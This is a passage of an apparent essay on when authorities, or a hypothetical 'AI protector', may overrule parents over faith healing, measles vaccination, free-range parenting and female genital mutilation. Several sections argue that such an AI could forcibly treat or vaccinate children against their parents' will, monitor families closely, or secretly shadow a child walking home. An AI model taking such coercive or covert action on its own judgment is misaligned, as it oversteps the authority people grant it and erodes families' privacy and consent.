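*An Idaho sheriff's daunting battle to investigate* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) quotes the testimony of Dan Sevy, a Followers member who lost two sons and asked Idaho senators, "who do you better obey, God or man?" If parents believe God forbids medicine, the threat of prison may not change their minds, and the state will end up jailing grieving parents who loved their child. Warren Christopher, who represented the Christian Science church in the Walker case, said a trial would only put such parents through "additional trauma" (*Asks Manslaughter Charge in Child's Death*, Los Angeles Times).

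Defenders also question whether the state judges medicine and prayer by the same standard. A Seventh-day Adventist witness asked the Oregon committee how many children had died because of medical treatment, and said nobody had that figure. Doctors do kill some patients by mistake, but that isn't a good reason to withhold insulin from a diabetic child, who will almost certainly die without it. A committee member also pointed out that doctors who harm patients are held accountable, which is why they carry malpractice insurance.

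The strongest defence of exemptions is that the state may rescue a child but should not punish her parents. A conviction cannot help a child who has already died, and fear of prosecution might lead other parents to hide an illness until it is too late. The 1983 federal rule allowed states to excuse parents and still send their child to hospital.

The main trouble with this defence is that the state can rescue a child only if somebody finds out in time. When a Followers child dies in Idaho, a relative or church elder calls the coroner rather than an ambulance, so officials often learn of an illness only after the child has died. Because the state has no way to discover these illnesses itself, it depends on parents to seek help, and prosecution is one of its few ways of pushing them to. The American Academy of Pediatrics also objects that exemptions "do not protect all children equally", as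 Contemporary Pediatrics reports. If two babies die of untreated pneumonia in Idaho, prosecutors can charge the parents who did not bother to call a doctor but not the parents who prayed.

This reply would be weaker if an AI protector could discover serious illness early, because it could then treat the child, and punishing the parents would seldom be necessary. But to do that it might have to monitor families closely, which has drawbacks even when no child is ill.

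### When a better treatment removes the conflict

Jehovah's Witness parents want treatment for their children, so many disputes with them disappear if surgeons can operate without a transfusion. Washington's law covered children whose parents "grossly and wilfully" neglected their medical care, and Lindberg doubted that it applied to parents who refused blood but accepted a substitute. One such substitute is the machine that J, the apprentice electrician, accepted.

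Alternatives to transfusion don't always work. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Jehovah's Witness* describes a sixteen-year-old Witness who needed surgery after a car accident in Georgia. Surgeons operated without a transfusion, as he had asked, but his blood count kept falling. He and his mother still refused blood, and the hospital asked a court to appoint a guardian. For A, the English boy with leukaemia, treatment without blood was much less likely to succeed. When the alternative is that much worse, someone still has to decide how much extra risk parents may accept for a child.

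A capable AI might narrow that gap by helping to develop a blood substitute that Witnesses accept, or by predicting which children are likely to bleed heavily so that doctors can prepare them weeks before an operation. An AI protector should look for a treatment the parents can accept before it overrules them, unless the search would delay care for a child who is bleeding.

The Followers of Christ would refuse even a better drug, because it would still be medicine. Nathan Kangas, an elder in one of the Idaho churches, has lost three of his 65 grandchildren. He told Dutton that parents must set an example by keeping their children away from doctors, so that the children will not be cursed for turning to medicine later in life.

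Some parents in faith-healing churches might be relieved to be overruled, as a deputy district attorney told the Oregon House Judiciary Committee. Swan said she would have accepted permission to see a doctor, but was too afraid to go while her church forbade it. Even Kangas says God can forgive a single visit made out of fear, as long as the person repents and never goes again. If an AI protector treated a child against her parents' will, the parents would not have made even that one visit. Other parents would see forced treatment as an attack on the child's soul, however much medicine improved.

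A family that rejects all medicine may also need overruling more than once, since a child who survives appendicitis at six may get pneumonia at nine. An Oregon judge dealt with this problem after Blair and Taylor Edwards's newborn son, Hayden, died in 2023. The parents spent 30 days in jail and are on probation for five years, during which they must take their four surviving children for regular check-ups and follow all medical recommendations. After a first preventable death, an AI protector could require the same check-ups and adherence to medical recommendations from parents like Malachi's, instead of taking their other children away.

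## Refused vaccines: when the risk also falls on other children

Parents who refuse insulin for a diabetic son endanger only that son. Refusing the measles vaccine usually adds little to a child's own risk, but it makes measles slightly more likely to reach other children, including babies too young for the vaccine. Since the AI protector may stop people who endanger others, it might have grounds to overrule these parents even when the risk to their own child falls below the harm threshold.

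### How refusals add up

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18. If a proportion p of the population is immune, one patient infects R0 × (1 − p) people on average. An outbreak dies out when that number stays below one, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. For measles, the threshold is between about 92 per cent (1 − 1/12) and about 94 per cent (1 − 1/18).

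Coverage must be slightly higher than the threshold because vaccines sometimes fail. The federal health agency CDC (2026) estimates that two doses of the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, are 97 per cent effective against measles. Reaching the threshold therefore takes coverage of about 95 to 97 per cent.

Coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, according to Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*. This increased the unvaccinated share by more than half. At the new level about 90 per cent of the children are immune, so a patient who mixed only with children like these would infect between 1.2 and 1.9 others, and the outbreak would grow. The formula also assumes that people mix at random, but unvaccinated children often share a school or a church, where measles can spread quickly even when national coverage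 is high.

A single refusal is still fairly safe for the child herself. Parkinson reports that about 280,000 kindergartners were at risk in 2025–26. The highest count of American measles deaths this year is 17. Even if all 17 had been among those kindergartners, about one in 16,000 would have died, which is less than the yearly risk on the road Nair and colleagues cited. But an unvaccinated child is this safe mainly because other parents vaccinated theirs. Before the vaccine, measles killed 400 to 500 Americans a year and hospitalized about 48,000.

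### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The United States recorded 6,943 measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, up from 2,289 in 2025 and the most in any year since 1991. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) reports that 775 of this year's patients went to hospital and that about 97 per cent were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's measles elimination status, held since 2000, because the virus had been spreading for at least 12 months. One expert told HealthDay (2026) that the surge was "years in the making" and reflected long-standing undervaccination in some communities.

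Measles killed three Americans in 2025. Good Morning America (2026) reports that two were unvaccinated school-aged children in Texas and the third was an unvaccinated adult in New Mexico. Counts for 2026 differ because health officials have not yet agreed on what makes a death measles-related. The CDC lists 12, Parkinson found at least 15 in state reports, and NBC News counted 17, according to Inquisitr's *CDC alert warns of measles risk in pregnancy* (2026).

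Several of the dead were very young. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pa. officials say infant was 1 of 2 measles-related deaths* (2026) reported in August that one was an infant in Lancaster County. In November, Virginia announced the death of a child under five, its first measles death since 1978. NBC's count also includes two babies, in Wisconsin and Indiana, who caught measles in the womb. Nobody could have vaccinated those two, so their safety depended on their mothers' immunity and on the people around their mothers.

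The danger to a child who catches measles is harder to estimate. Dividing this year's deaths by confirmed cases gives a risk of between one in 400 and one in 600, but the figure varies widely by place. CIDRAP's *Virginia, Pennsylvania report new measles deaths, bringing US total to 13* reports nine deaths among 1,638 cases in Pennsylvania, or about one in 180. By July, South Carolina had had 670 cases, and nobody in the country had died of measles this year. Patients' ages and health differ between outbreaks, and officials probably miss many mild cases, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is.

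### From smallpox to storybooks

American law on compulsory vaccination starts with a case about an adult. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated or pay a five-dollar fine. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused both and said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his fine, holding that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. Justice John Marshall Harlan suggested that the result might be different for someone whose health made vaccination dangerous.

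*Zucht v. King* (1922) extended this power to schools. San Antonio had kept Rosalyn Zucht out of school because she had no vaccination certificate, although there was no outbreak at the time. The justices unanimously ruled against her because they considered the matter already settled by *Jacobson*. Requiring vaccination before an outbreak makes sense if the aim is herd immunity, because a city that waits for an outbreak is too late to prevent it.

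Neither ruling was about religion, and *Prince* mentioned vaccines only in passing. The main modern rule on religious objections comes from *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a case about two men who were fired and then denied unemployment benefits for taking peyote in a Native American Church ceremony. Justice Antonin Scalia held that a neutral and generally applicable law may burden religion without any special justification. A law is neutral if it does not single out religion, and generally applicable if it does not excuse comparable conduct for other reasons. A law that fails either condition must pass a much stricter test, under which the state must show that the law serves an interest of the highest order by narrow means. Scalia gave compulsory vaccination as an example of a duty that would be in danger if every believer could demand an exemption.

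*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) gave parents a possible argument against vaccine requirements. A Maryland school board had stopped letting parents withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The justices sided with the religious parents and held that the stricter test applies, even to a neutral and general policy, when the policy threatens a child's religious upbringing as compulsory high school threatened the Amish in *Yoder*. To use this argument, objectors to vaccination had to show that a vaccine requirement poses the same kind of threat.

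### The Amish schools of New York

Starting in 1966, New York let families with sincere religious objections send unvaccinated children to school. After measles spread through Orthodox Jewish communities in the state, legislators repealed the religious exemption in June 2019 but kept the medical one. Curtis (2026), who sides with the Amish in *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*, points out that health workers had contained the outbreak without any deaths and thinks the state should have tried more persuasion.

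In 2022, New York fined three private Amish schools, which take only Amish pupils, a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. One of the schools, Shady Lane School in Clymer, sued with Joseph Miller, a member of its board, and other Amish plaintiffs. They lost in a federal trial court in 2024 and again in the Second Circuit in March 2025. The appeals judges wrote that New York's law was "not equivalent to the existential threat the Amish faced" in *Yoder* (Walsh, 2025, *Supreme Court Orders New Review of Religious Exemptions to School Vaccines*).

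In December 2025, the Supreme Court told the Second Circuit to reconsider *Miller v. McDonald* in light of *Mahmoud*, but it did not rule that the Amish were right. The Second Circuit ruled for New York again, as *Second Circuit Upholds New York Vaccine Mandate Against the Amish* (Terrell, 2026) reported in July. By October the Amish had gone back to the Supreme Court, and *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* (Wooten, 2026) reported that the dispute could be heard there a second time.

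New York has the stronger argument about *Yoder*, because a vaccinated child can still grow up Amish. The Amish can reply that, for them, vaccinating is itself the injury, since the law makes them choose between disobeying God and giving up their schools.

Even inside an Amish community, the risk falls on people who have not accepted it, which also weakens the Amish case for refusing vaccines. A community cannot accept a risk on behalf of its babies, and not all its adults agree. Cory Anderson, an Amish man who studies Amish health at Penn State, told Curtis that "positions vary" on vaccination.

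### Why a doctor's note counts and a belief does not

The objectors' best argument is that New York's vaccine law is not generally applicable. A child with a medical exemption can spread measles as easily as a child with a religious one, so if the state can accept the first exemption, it should be able to accept the second. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a case about Covid restrictions on prayer meetings at home. It held that a law is not generally applicable if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise, and that whether two activities are comparable depends on the risks they pose.

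James Childs of Maine relied on the same inequality. Maine ended its religious exemption in 2019, and voters backed the change in a referendum the next year. Childs could not enrol his son in eighth grade this August and now pays for remote lessons. He accepts that Maine may require vaccines but objects, as a Christian, to those he links to aborted fetuses. Manufacturers do grow the rubella part of the MMR vaccine in cells descended from a fetus aborted in the 1960s, although NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) says he offers no evidence for the link. Making the vaccine requires no new abortions. Manufacturers grow the measles part in chicken cells, so an AI protector could meet much of his objection by offering a separate measles vaccine.

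On 3 December 2026, the Supreme Court refused Childs's emergency request to have his son admitted while the lawsuit continues. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted it. The Court had also turned down a New York mother's emergency request in September. Neither refusal decides whether the Constitution requires a religious exemption. The justices considered only whether to step in before the lower courts finished, and they can decline for reasons unrelated to who should win. Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026) notes that the order was unsigned and that even Alito and Gorsuch gave no explanation.

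States give two reasons for treating medical exemptions differently from religious ones. The first is that a medical exemption serves the law's purpose of protecting children's health, because it spares a child whom the vaccine might harm. The second is that medical exemptions are rare and scattered, while religious objectors tend to live near one another and send their children to the same schools.

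The point about purpose is reasonable, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the law exists to stop outbreaks, since the virus spreads the same way whatever the reason for the exemption. The point about numbers answers the objection directly, but it also implies that a state with very high coverage could allow a few religious exemptions. An AI protector could work out how many each school had room for, after setting places aside for children who cannot safely have the vaccine. A family's freedom to refuse would then depend on how many of its neighbours had already refused. That is a strange way to treat a religious belief, but it reflects the actual danger to other children. It would not help the Amish schools, where too many pupils are unvaccinated for any safe limit to cover them all.

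### Exclusion or injection

Maine keeps Childs's son out of school but does not vaccinate him against his father's wishes. Forced vaccination has happened, though rarely. During a 1991 measles outbreak in Philadelphia, a judge ordered it for some children from faith-healing churches where the disease had already killed several children.

Excluding an unvaccinated child from school is milder for the parents than compulsory vaccination, but less clearly so for the child. An injection takes a few seconds, while a boy shut out of school may lose years of lessons and friends because of his father's decision. Exclusion also removes only his risk of catching measles in class, and otherwise leaves him as likely to die of it as before. If the AI protector considered only this boy's interests, it might well choose the injection.

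But it would then need a reason to overrule his parents for his own sake, and in an ordinary year the risk to him is too small. An outbreak changes that, because if he is almost certain to catch measles, his risk of dying is around one in 500. That is about twenty times the yearly risk of dying on the road, but far below the 5 per cent limit that Nair and colleagues suggested. The vaccine easily meets most of Diekema's other conditions, because it works and has few serious side effects. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for a treatment this minor than for chemotherapy, but a parent who believes the vaccine is sinful will not consider it minor.

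The case for excluding unvaccinated children from school is stronger because it rests on protecting other children. Nobody has a right to bring a serious infection into a classroom, and keeping a child at home removes most of that danger without forcing a vaccine on her. An AI protector could also make exclusion much shorter than a school year. If it tracked infections closely, it could let unvaccinated children attend when there was no measles nearby and send them home for a few weeks when a case appeared. But people with measles are contagious for about four days before the rash, so some exclusions would come too late. Tracking the virus well enough to avoid this might mean monitoring every family's health, including that of vaccinated families. A rule like Maine's keeps unvaccinated children out of school for longer, but it requires the state to know only whether they have had their shots.

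Exclusion should be the usual response, and forced vaccination a last resort for outbreaks that exclusion cannot contain. The hardest case for that rule is a family with a newborn. Suppose measles has reached the neighbourhood, and the protector sends an unvaccinated seven-year-old home from school, where she spends all day with her baby brother. He is too young for the vaccine, and the parents who refused it for her also decide what risks he runs. If she has probably been exposed and they will not keep the two apart, the protector can take one child out of the house or vaccinate the girl at once. Vaccination would be the milder intervention, and it can still prevent measles if given within three days of exposure.

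## Free-range parenting: when protection itself does harm

An eight-year-old whose parents let her walk home from school learns from doing it, whereas a child gains nothing from going without a measles vaccine. An AI protector that stopped her from walking home would remove a small danger but also prevent that learning. People often call this way of raising children free-range parenting, after *Free-Range Kids*, a book by Lenore Skenazy, who now runs the campaign group Let Grow. Police and child protection workers have visited some parents who practise it.

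### The Meitivs and Brittany Patterson

Rafi Meitiv was ten and his sister was six when they walked home together from a park in Silver Spring, Maryland, in a case that ran from 2014 into 2015. Someone saw them without an adult and called the authorities. In Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Protect Free-Range Parenting and Redefine Neglect*, Rafi, now 21, told Skenazy he remembers child protection workers threatening several times that night to take the children away, and making his father sign a promise to comply with their demands. Officials found the parents responsible for "unsubstantiated" neglect, which in Maryland means they could neither confirm it nor rule it out. The authorities picked up the children a second time, two blocks from home, but eventually cleared the parents.

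In 2024, while Brittany Patterson was at a doctor's appointment with another of her children, her ten-year-old son set off on foot for the small town of Mineral Bluff, Georgia, without telling anyone. Officers handcuffed Patterson in front of her family and charged her with reckless conduct. Deseret News (2026) reports that she didn't think the walk had put him in danger.

The Meitivs had judged their children ready, so an official could at least ask whether they had judged well. Patterson could have prevented her son's walk only by making sure an adult always had him in sight, so punishing her amounts to demanding constant supervision of a ten-year-old.

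### What counts as neglect

Neglect laws must cover many situations, so legislators write them in general terms. The Regulatory Review's *Restoring Independence in Child Neglect Laws*, which describes work by the law professor David Pimentel, gives Connecticut as an example. Neglect there includes denying a child "proper care and attention", but the statute does not define "proper". Many other states count putting a child at "risk" as neglect. Pimentel objects that nearly every parental decision trades one risk for another. A mother who needs to go to the pharmacy during a pandemic can leave her child at home or take him along, and he could be harmed either way.

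Under a law this vague, much depends on who sees the children. If a neighbour phones a hotline, an officer has to check, and a caseworker decides what a proper parent would have done. This can change how families live even if nobody goes to court. In Baldwin City, Kansas, a police officer visited Nick and Shaley Knickerbocker because their children, aged eight, six and four, had been playing outside, where Shaley could see them from the living room. A few months later, another officer escorted their six-year-old home from the park around the corner. Neither visit led to any action, but Shaley told Reason that she had begun questioning herself, and the family sold the house and moved to the country.

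In 2018, Utah became the first state to list activities that do not count as neglect. Under the law, quoted in Geraghty's *Building Sidewalks Back to the Playground*, parents may let a child walk or cycle to school, go to a nearby shop or park, play outdoors, or stay home for a reasonable time. The child's "basic needs" must be met, and she must be old and mature enough to avoid an "unreasonable risk of harm". Colorado's test is what a "reasonable and prudent parent" would consider safe for that particular child. Texas set a higher bar for officials, who must show "blatant disregard" by the parent and harm or immediate danger to the child. In 2025, by contrast, New Hampshire legislators considered extending the state's abuse law to a child's "emotional or psychological welfare", but they shelved the bill.

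Let Grow's *State Policy Maps* listed eleven states with independence laws in summer 2025. Indiana has since passed one, 93–0 in the House and 48–0 in the Senate, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana Senate sends ‘Let Kids Be Kids’ child supervision bill to governor* (2026). Kansas legislators also approved one unanimously this spring, and by May Reason counted 13 states.

Two Republicans and a Democrat want to make the change national. Their bill, the *Promoting Childhood Independence and Resilience Act of 2026*, would protect activities that a child does without direct supervision, such as playing outdoors, babysitting or waiting in a parked car, if a parent "reasonably believes" they suit the child's development. Allowing them would not be neglect unless the parent showed "an unreasonable disregard of a foreseeable risk of serious harm". To receive grants under the Child Abuse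 Prevention and Treatment Act, states would have to promise that parents need not fear an investigation solely for allowing such activities. Officials used the same grant programme in the 1970s to spread religious exemptions. The sponsors introduced the bill on 12 May, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 8757 (119th) Policy Lenses* lists it as still in committee.

The bill's test is close to Diekema's harm threshold, but it would work differently if an AI applied it. No parent can foresee that a certain driver will be looking at his phone on Thursday afternoon, while an advanced AI perhaps could. If the AI protector counted everything it could foresee, it would condemn parents for dangers they could not have known about. It would therefore have to decide separately whether the parents had been careless and whether the child needed help.

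An independence law doesn't always protect parents either. Virginia has had one since 2023. According to *It's Not a Crime to Trust Your Kids* (Skenazy, 2026), Karyann Parkinson of Williamsburg let her five-year-old son, Sam, walk to a pond in their gated neighbourhood this June to collect goose feathers. A security guard offered him a lift home, but Sam refused to get into a stranger's vehicle, so the guard walked him back and called the police. A judge convicted Parkinson of contributing to the delinquency of a minor and gave her a suspended six-month jail sentence. She will also spend seven years on the state's child abuse and neglect registry. Virginia's law had changed only the definition of neglect, and she believes the authorities chose another charge to get around it. She is appealing. The officials had reason to worry, since a five-year-old can drown in a pond, but the danger the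 guard had warned Sam about was "bad people".

### How dangerous it is to be out alone

Kidnapping by strangers is extremely rare. Reason cites the writer Warwick Cairns, who calculated that a child would have to stay outside alone for 750,000 years before a stranger was likely to take her. The U.S. Justice Department estimated that strangers or slight acquaintances committed 105 serious kidnappings of children in 2011, or about one for every 700,000 children in the country.

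Both numbers make free-range parenting look slightly safer than it is, because most of the children they cover were seldom out alone. But even if walking home alone made a girl ten times as likely to be kidnapped as the average child, her risk would be about one in 70,000 a year, a seventh of the yearly risk of dying on the road that Nair and colleagues cited.

Traffic is the more realistic danger. In 2025 a driver in North Carolina hit and killed a seven-year-old boy who was walking home from a nearby grocery shop. Prosecutors charged his parents with involuntary manslaughter and neglect, and a court set bond at $1.5 million each. Driving him would have carried some risk too, though a child is probably safer per mile in a car seat than on foot beside fast traffic. Whether an eight-year-old should walk home therefore depends much more on which roads she has to cross than on the danger from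 strangers.

### What children lose

Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023), in *Decline in Independent Activity*, argue that keeping children under supervision also harms them and is a major cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among young people. Children have lost a lot of freedom. In England, 86 per cent of primary school children were allowed to walk home from school alone in 1971, 35 per cent in 1990 and 25 per cent in 2010. In the United States, the share who walked or cycled to school fell from 47.7 per cent in 1969 to 12.7 per cent in 2009. Meanwhile, the suicide rate among American children under 15 rose 3.5-fold between 1950 and 2005, and another 2.4-fold by 2020.

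Gray and colleagues connect the two trends through locus of control, which is whether a person believes that she or outside forces decide what happens to her. A girl who takes a wrong turn and finds her way back learns that she can solve problems. People who believe this about themselves are less prone to anxiety and depression. There is less evidence linking a child's experience to that belief, and Gray and colleagues knew of only one study that examined the link directly. In that study, mothers watched their young children work on a problem. Children whose mothers supported their independence had a stronger sense of control than those whose mothers took over or helped without being asked.

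Their best comparison comes from Zurich in the early 1990s. Some five-year-olds there could play outside unsupervised, while traffic kept others of the same age indoors in neighbourhoods that were no poorer. Those who played outside had more than twice as many friends and better motor and social skills. Trips to the park with a parent did not make up the difference, partly because parents got bored and went home. This is better evidence than most because traffic, not the child's temperament, determined who could go out, although parents do have some choice about where they live.

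Gray and colleagues admit that most of their studies are correlational, so children may get more freedom because they are already confident. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Child suicide rose fastest after 2005, when American children had already stopped walking to school and English children had lost most of their freedom. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt agrees that children need more unsupervised play but also blames life online, whereas Gray and colleagues think the evidence against screens is weak. Gray sits on Let Grow's board, as the paper discloses.

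Newer work hasn't settled the question. In *Neighborhood Social Processes and Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms*, teenagers who felt able to get around their neighbourhood later reported fewer symptoms of depression, but this is another correlation. More than 1,000 American schools use Let Grow's play clubs or its exercises, in which children do something new on their own. Geraghty links these to resilience and academic gains, but his source is Let Grow's own annual review. A trial that randomly gave some children more independence would provide better evidence than any of this. For now, an AI protector should count lost independence as a real harm when deciding whether to stop a child, while acknowledging that the size of that harm is unknown.

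### "Immoral and therefore dangerous"

Adults are also poor judges of how much danger an unattended child is in. *No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) reports six studies in which people read about a child left alone for a short time and rated the danger on a ten-point scale. The child's situation stayed the same, but the mother was away by accident in some versions and working, volunteering, relaxing or meeting a lover in others. The textbook publisher Macmillan gives the average rating as 5.47 for the accident and 8.28 for the affair. If anything, the ratings should have gone the other way, because a mother who means to leave can lock the door and put out a snack first.

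Participants might have been using the danger scale to express disapproval. To check, the researchers let people say separately whether the mother had done something wrong. They expected the danger ratings to drop, but the ratings went up, according to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016). The researchers concluded that people think leaving a child alone is "immoral and therefore dangerous" (quoted in WGBH, 2016).

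The participants rated the danger to imaginary children, which is different from deciding whether to call the police. Still, the result suggests that hotline calls partly reflect what callers think of the parent. Debra Harrell of South Carolina let her nine-year-old play in a park while she worked a shift at McDonald's, and the authorities took the girl away for 17 days (Office of Rep. Jennifer McClellan, 2026). Stanford, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that only some people can afford to have their children supervised around the clock. An AI protector that learned what is dangerous from hotline calls and old neglect findings would also learn this prejudice. It should instead judge danger by how often children in similar situations have come to harm.

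### The case for caution

Some parents who leave their children alone are neglecting them badly. In 2018, a court in Alexandria, Virginia, sentenced Patricia Gamble to three years in prison. Her children, aged twelve, five and one, had been alone in a dark, filthy basement and had not seen her for three days, according to the City of Alexandria's *Woman Sentenced for Cruelty to Children* (2018). Utah's law would not have excused her, because it applies only when parents meet a child's basic needs.

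The worry is that nobody would find such children. To a passer-by, a twelve-year-old whose parents trust her to buy milk looks the same as one whose mother has been gone for days. The federal bill would forbid an investigation if the child's independence were the only reason for it, but officials may need to ask a few questions to find out whether it is. A law can let officials ask those questions without letting them threaten the family, as Rafi Meitiv remembers officials threatening his.

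Pimentel would hold parents liable only for intentional acts that endanger a child. That may be a fair rule for punishing parents, but a protector that used it to decide when to step in would fail a toddler who wanders off while her father is too drunk to notice. Some free-range parenting bills also cover much more than walks to school. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to child welfare and appropriate independent childhood activities* (2026), as introduced, would stop officials from confirming neglect that resulted solely from a parent not knowing something that a reasonable parent from the same culture would not have "known, understood, or practiced". Parents in a faith-healing church might well try to use that exception.

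### The unseen guardian

An AI protector could let the eight-year-old walk home, watch her the whole way, and step in only if a car was about to hit her. That might seem to avoid this dispute, but nobody has tested such a guardian on children, so the nearest evidence is about human adults.

Much of the evidence on how adults' presence affects play is discouraging. Gray and colleagues describe kindergartners who looked at pictures of children having fun and generally called it play only if there was no adult in the picture. In 20 parks in Durham, North Carolina, children were far more likely to play vigorously when no adult was obviously looking after them. In one experiment, children smiled more and became more absorbed when they had chosen the activity and no adult was near than when they had no choice and an adult was there. But that experiment changed both the choice and the adult's presence,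 and the kindergartners seem to have assumed that any adult in the picture was in charge. Perhaps an adult spoils play by directing it, not by being ready to pull a child out of a river. Gray and colleagues recommend play sessions with "an adult present just for safety".

As long as the girl doesn't know about the guardian, she gets nearly all the benefits of the walk. The youth leaders Perske met in Stockholm relied on a similar secret when they arranged to be "called away". If they had secretly followed the group, the members would have learned the same streets but would have had reason to feel cheated when they found out. A whole society could not keep such a secret for long, since adults would know what the AI protector does and children would hear them talking. A girl who learned the truth at twelve might wonder whether she had really done the things she thought she had done alone.

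It would be better to tell the child about the guardian from the start, but the effect would then depend heavily on what she expects it to do. People learn to swim with a lifeguard at the side of the pool, and someone who swims across knows she did it herself. If Gray and colleagues are right, a child who expects rescue from every wrong turn would learn that something else controls what happens to her. She might also stop looking before she crosses the road. The guardian would therefore have to allow wrong turns, grazed knees and quarrels, and children would have to see that it did. It also could not report every detour to her mother, or the walk would become supervised again.

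Waiting until the last moment is also risky, because the guardian can be surer that the danger is real but has less time to prevent it. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 11 metres in a second. It would often be better for the guardian to slow down a driver who hasn't seen the child than to intervene with the child herself, and its bargain with adults already allows that. If it did this rarely enough that she still learned to look both ways, she would still have to find her own way home, and nobody would have to overrule her parents.

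## Dangerous traditions: ban them, make them safer or leave them alone

Slowing down a car makes an eight-year-old's walk home safer without changing the walk. A circumcision rite is harder to make safer without changing it, because the cut is its purpose. If parents are sending their thirteen-year-old son to be circumcised far from any hospital, an AI protector could forbid the rite, leave it alone, or ask the elder performing it to use a sterile blade and let a nurse stand by.

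The right choice depends on how badly a tradition can hurt the child, whether the damage is permanent, what the child gains, and whether she can still refuse when she is older. Cutting off part of a five-year-old girl's genitals does permanent damage, whereas an Amish teenager who leaves school at fourteen can return to it as an adult.

### Female genital mutilation

Female genital mutilation (FGM) means removing part or all of a girl's external genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025) divides it into four types. Type 1 removes some or all of the clitoral glans, or the fold of skin around it. Type 2 also removes the inner labia. Type 3 narrows the vaginal opening by repositioning the labia and sometimes stitching them. Type 4 covers every other injury to the genitals, including a prick. Girls can die of bleeding or infection,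 and survivors may have pain during sex, trouble urinating and dangerous births. The risks grow with the severity of the cut, and no type improves a girl's health.

More than 230 million girls and women alive today have undergone female genital mutilation. UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026) puts the number at risk in 2026 at 4.5 million, many of them under five. Since 1990, the share of girls who undergo it has fallen from one in two to one in three, and half of that decline came in the past decade.

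Parents who have a daughter cut are seldom trying to hurt her. Many believe that it prepares her for marriage or that their religion requires it, and they fear that other families will reject her if she isn't cut. She may gain acceptance this way, but only because her neighbours think less of uncut girls. If every family stopped at once, she could be accepted without being injured, but one mother can't bring that about alone.

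Matanda, Van Eekert and colleagues (2023), in *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, reviewed 115 studies and concluded that a law alone changes neither attitudes to FGM nor how common it is. Laws helped more where people were already turning against FGM and officials enforced the ban in ways that suited local conditions. A law that ignores those conditions can change the practice without ending it. For example, parents might have a girl cut as a baby, before she has a teacher who could notice.

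Even where FGM declines after a ban, it is hard to tell whether the ban caused the decline. Nigeria passed a federal ban in 2015, and *Evaluating the effectiveness of the violence against persons prohibition act* (Nzeribe, Amadin and colleagues, 2026) compares national surveys from before and after. Among women aged 15 to 49, the share who had undergone FGM fell from 42.7 per cent in 2016–17 to 33 per cent in 2021. The ban can't explain much of this fall, since most of these women were already past the usual age for cutting when it passed. The share of their daughters who had been cut is more relevant, and it rose from 16.9 per cent in 2011 to 23.9 per cent just after the ban, then fell to 12.4 per cent. Nzeribe and colleagues describe the link between the ban and the decline as an association and warn that a ban may make women less willing to admit to cutting.

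Work with whole communities has a better record. Matanda and colleagues rated health education, community discussions, media campaigns, the help of religious leaders and schooling for girls as successful. But the community programmes changed attitudes more reliably than behaviour, and persuading cutters to give up their trade did not work. In Kajiado County, Kenya, the charity Amref helped Maasai communities replace cutting with another rite of passage. *The impact of community led alternative rite of passage* credits the programme with a 24.2 per cent fall in FGM, but the result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10), and the three northern counties used for comparison differ from Kajiado in many other ways. Matanda, Mchenga and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting social norms, behavioural intentions and opposition to female genital mutilation*, still describe the quantitative evidence on community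 programmes as limited.

An AI protector could support all of this work without overruling anyone. But a girl whose parents plan to have her cut tomorrow cannot wait for her neighbours to change their minds. The AI protector should stop the cutting, because the injury is severe and permanent, does nothing for her health, and takes away her chance to refuse later. Its bargain with adults lets her choose to be cut at twenty if she wants to.

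### The Gambian ban

President Yahya Jammeh surprised many Gambians when he banned female genital mutilation (FGM) in 2015. About 73 per cent of the country's women have undergone it. *Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025) argues that the law had less credibility from the start because Jammeh was a dictator. Nobody enforced it for eight years. Even so, the share of women who wanted FGM to continue fell from 65 per cent in 2013 to 46 per cent in 2020.

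In January 2023, campaigners in the Gambia received a tip-off about a ceremony for eight girls, three of whom had already undergone FGM. That August, a court convicted the cutter and two mothers and fined each of them 15,000 dalasis, about $250. Cutters are often respected elders, and the idea that they might go to prison appalled many Gambians. A well-known imam, Abdoulie Fatty, paid the fines. The country's Supreme Islamic Council urged the government to reconsider the ban, and in March 2024 only 4 of the 47 legislators present voted against a bill to lift it.

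Women's groups then brought survivors to testify, lobbied legislators and obtained a ruling from Al-Azhar University in Cairo that Islam does not require FGM, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). In July 2024 the National Assembly rejected the bill by 34 votes to 19. Touray (2026), in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, credits months of organising by feminists. Somji adds that foreign donors privately threatened to withdraw their money. That pressure may have helped, but foreign money also strengthened the claim that the West had imposed the ban.

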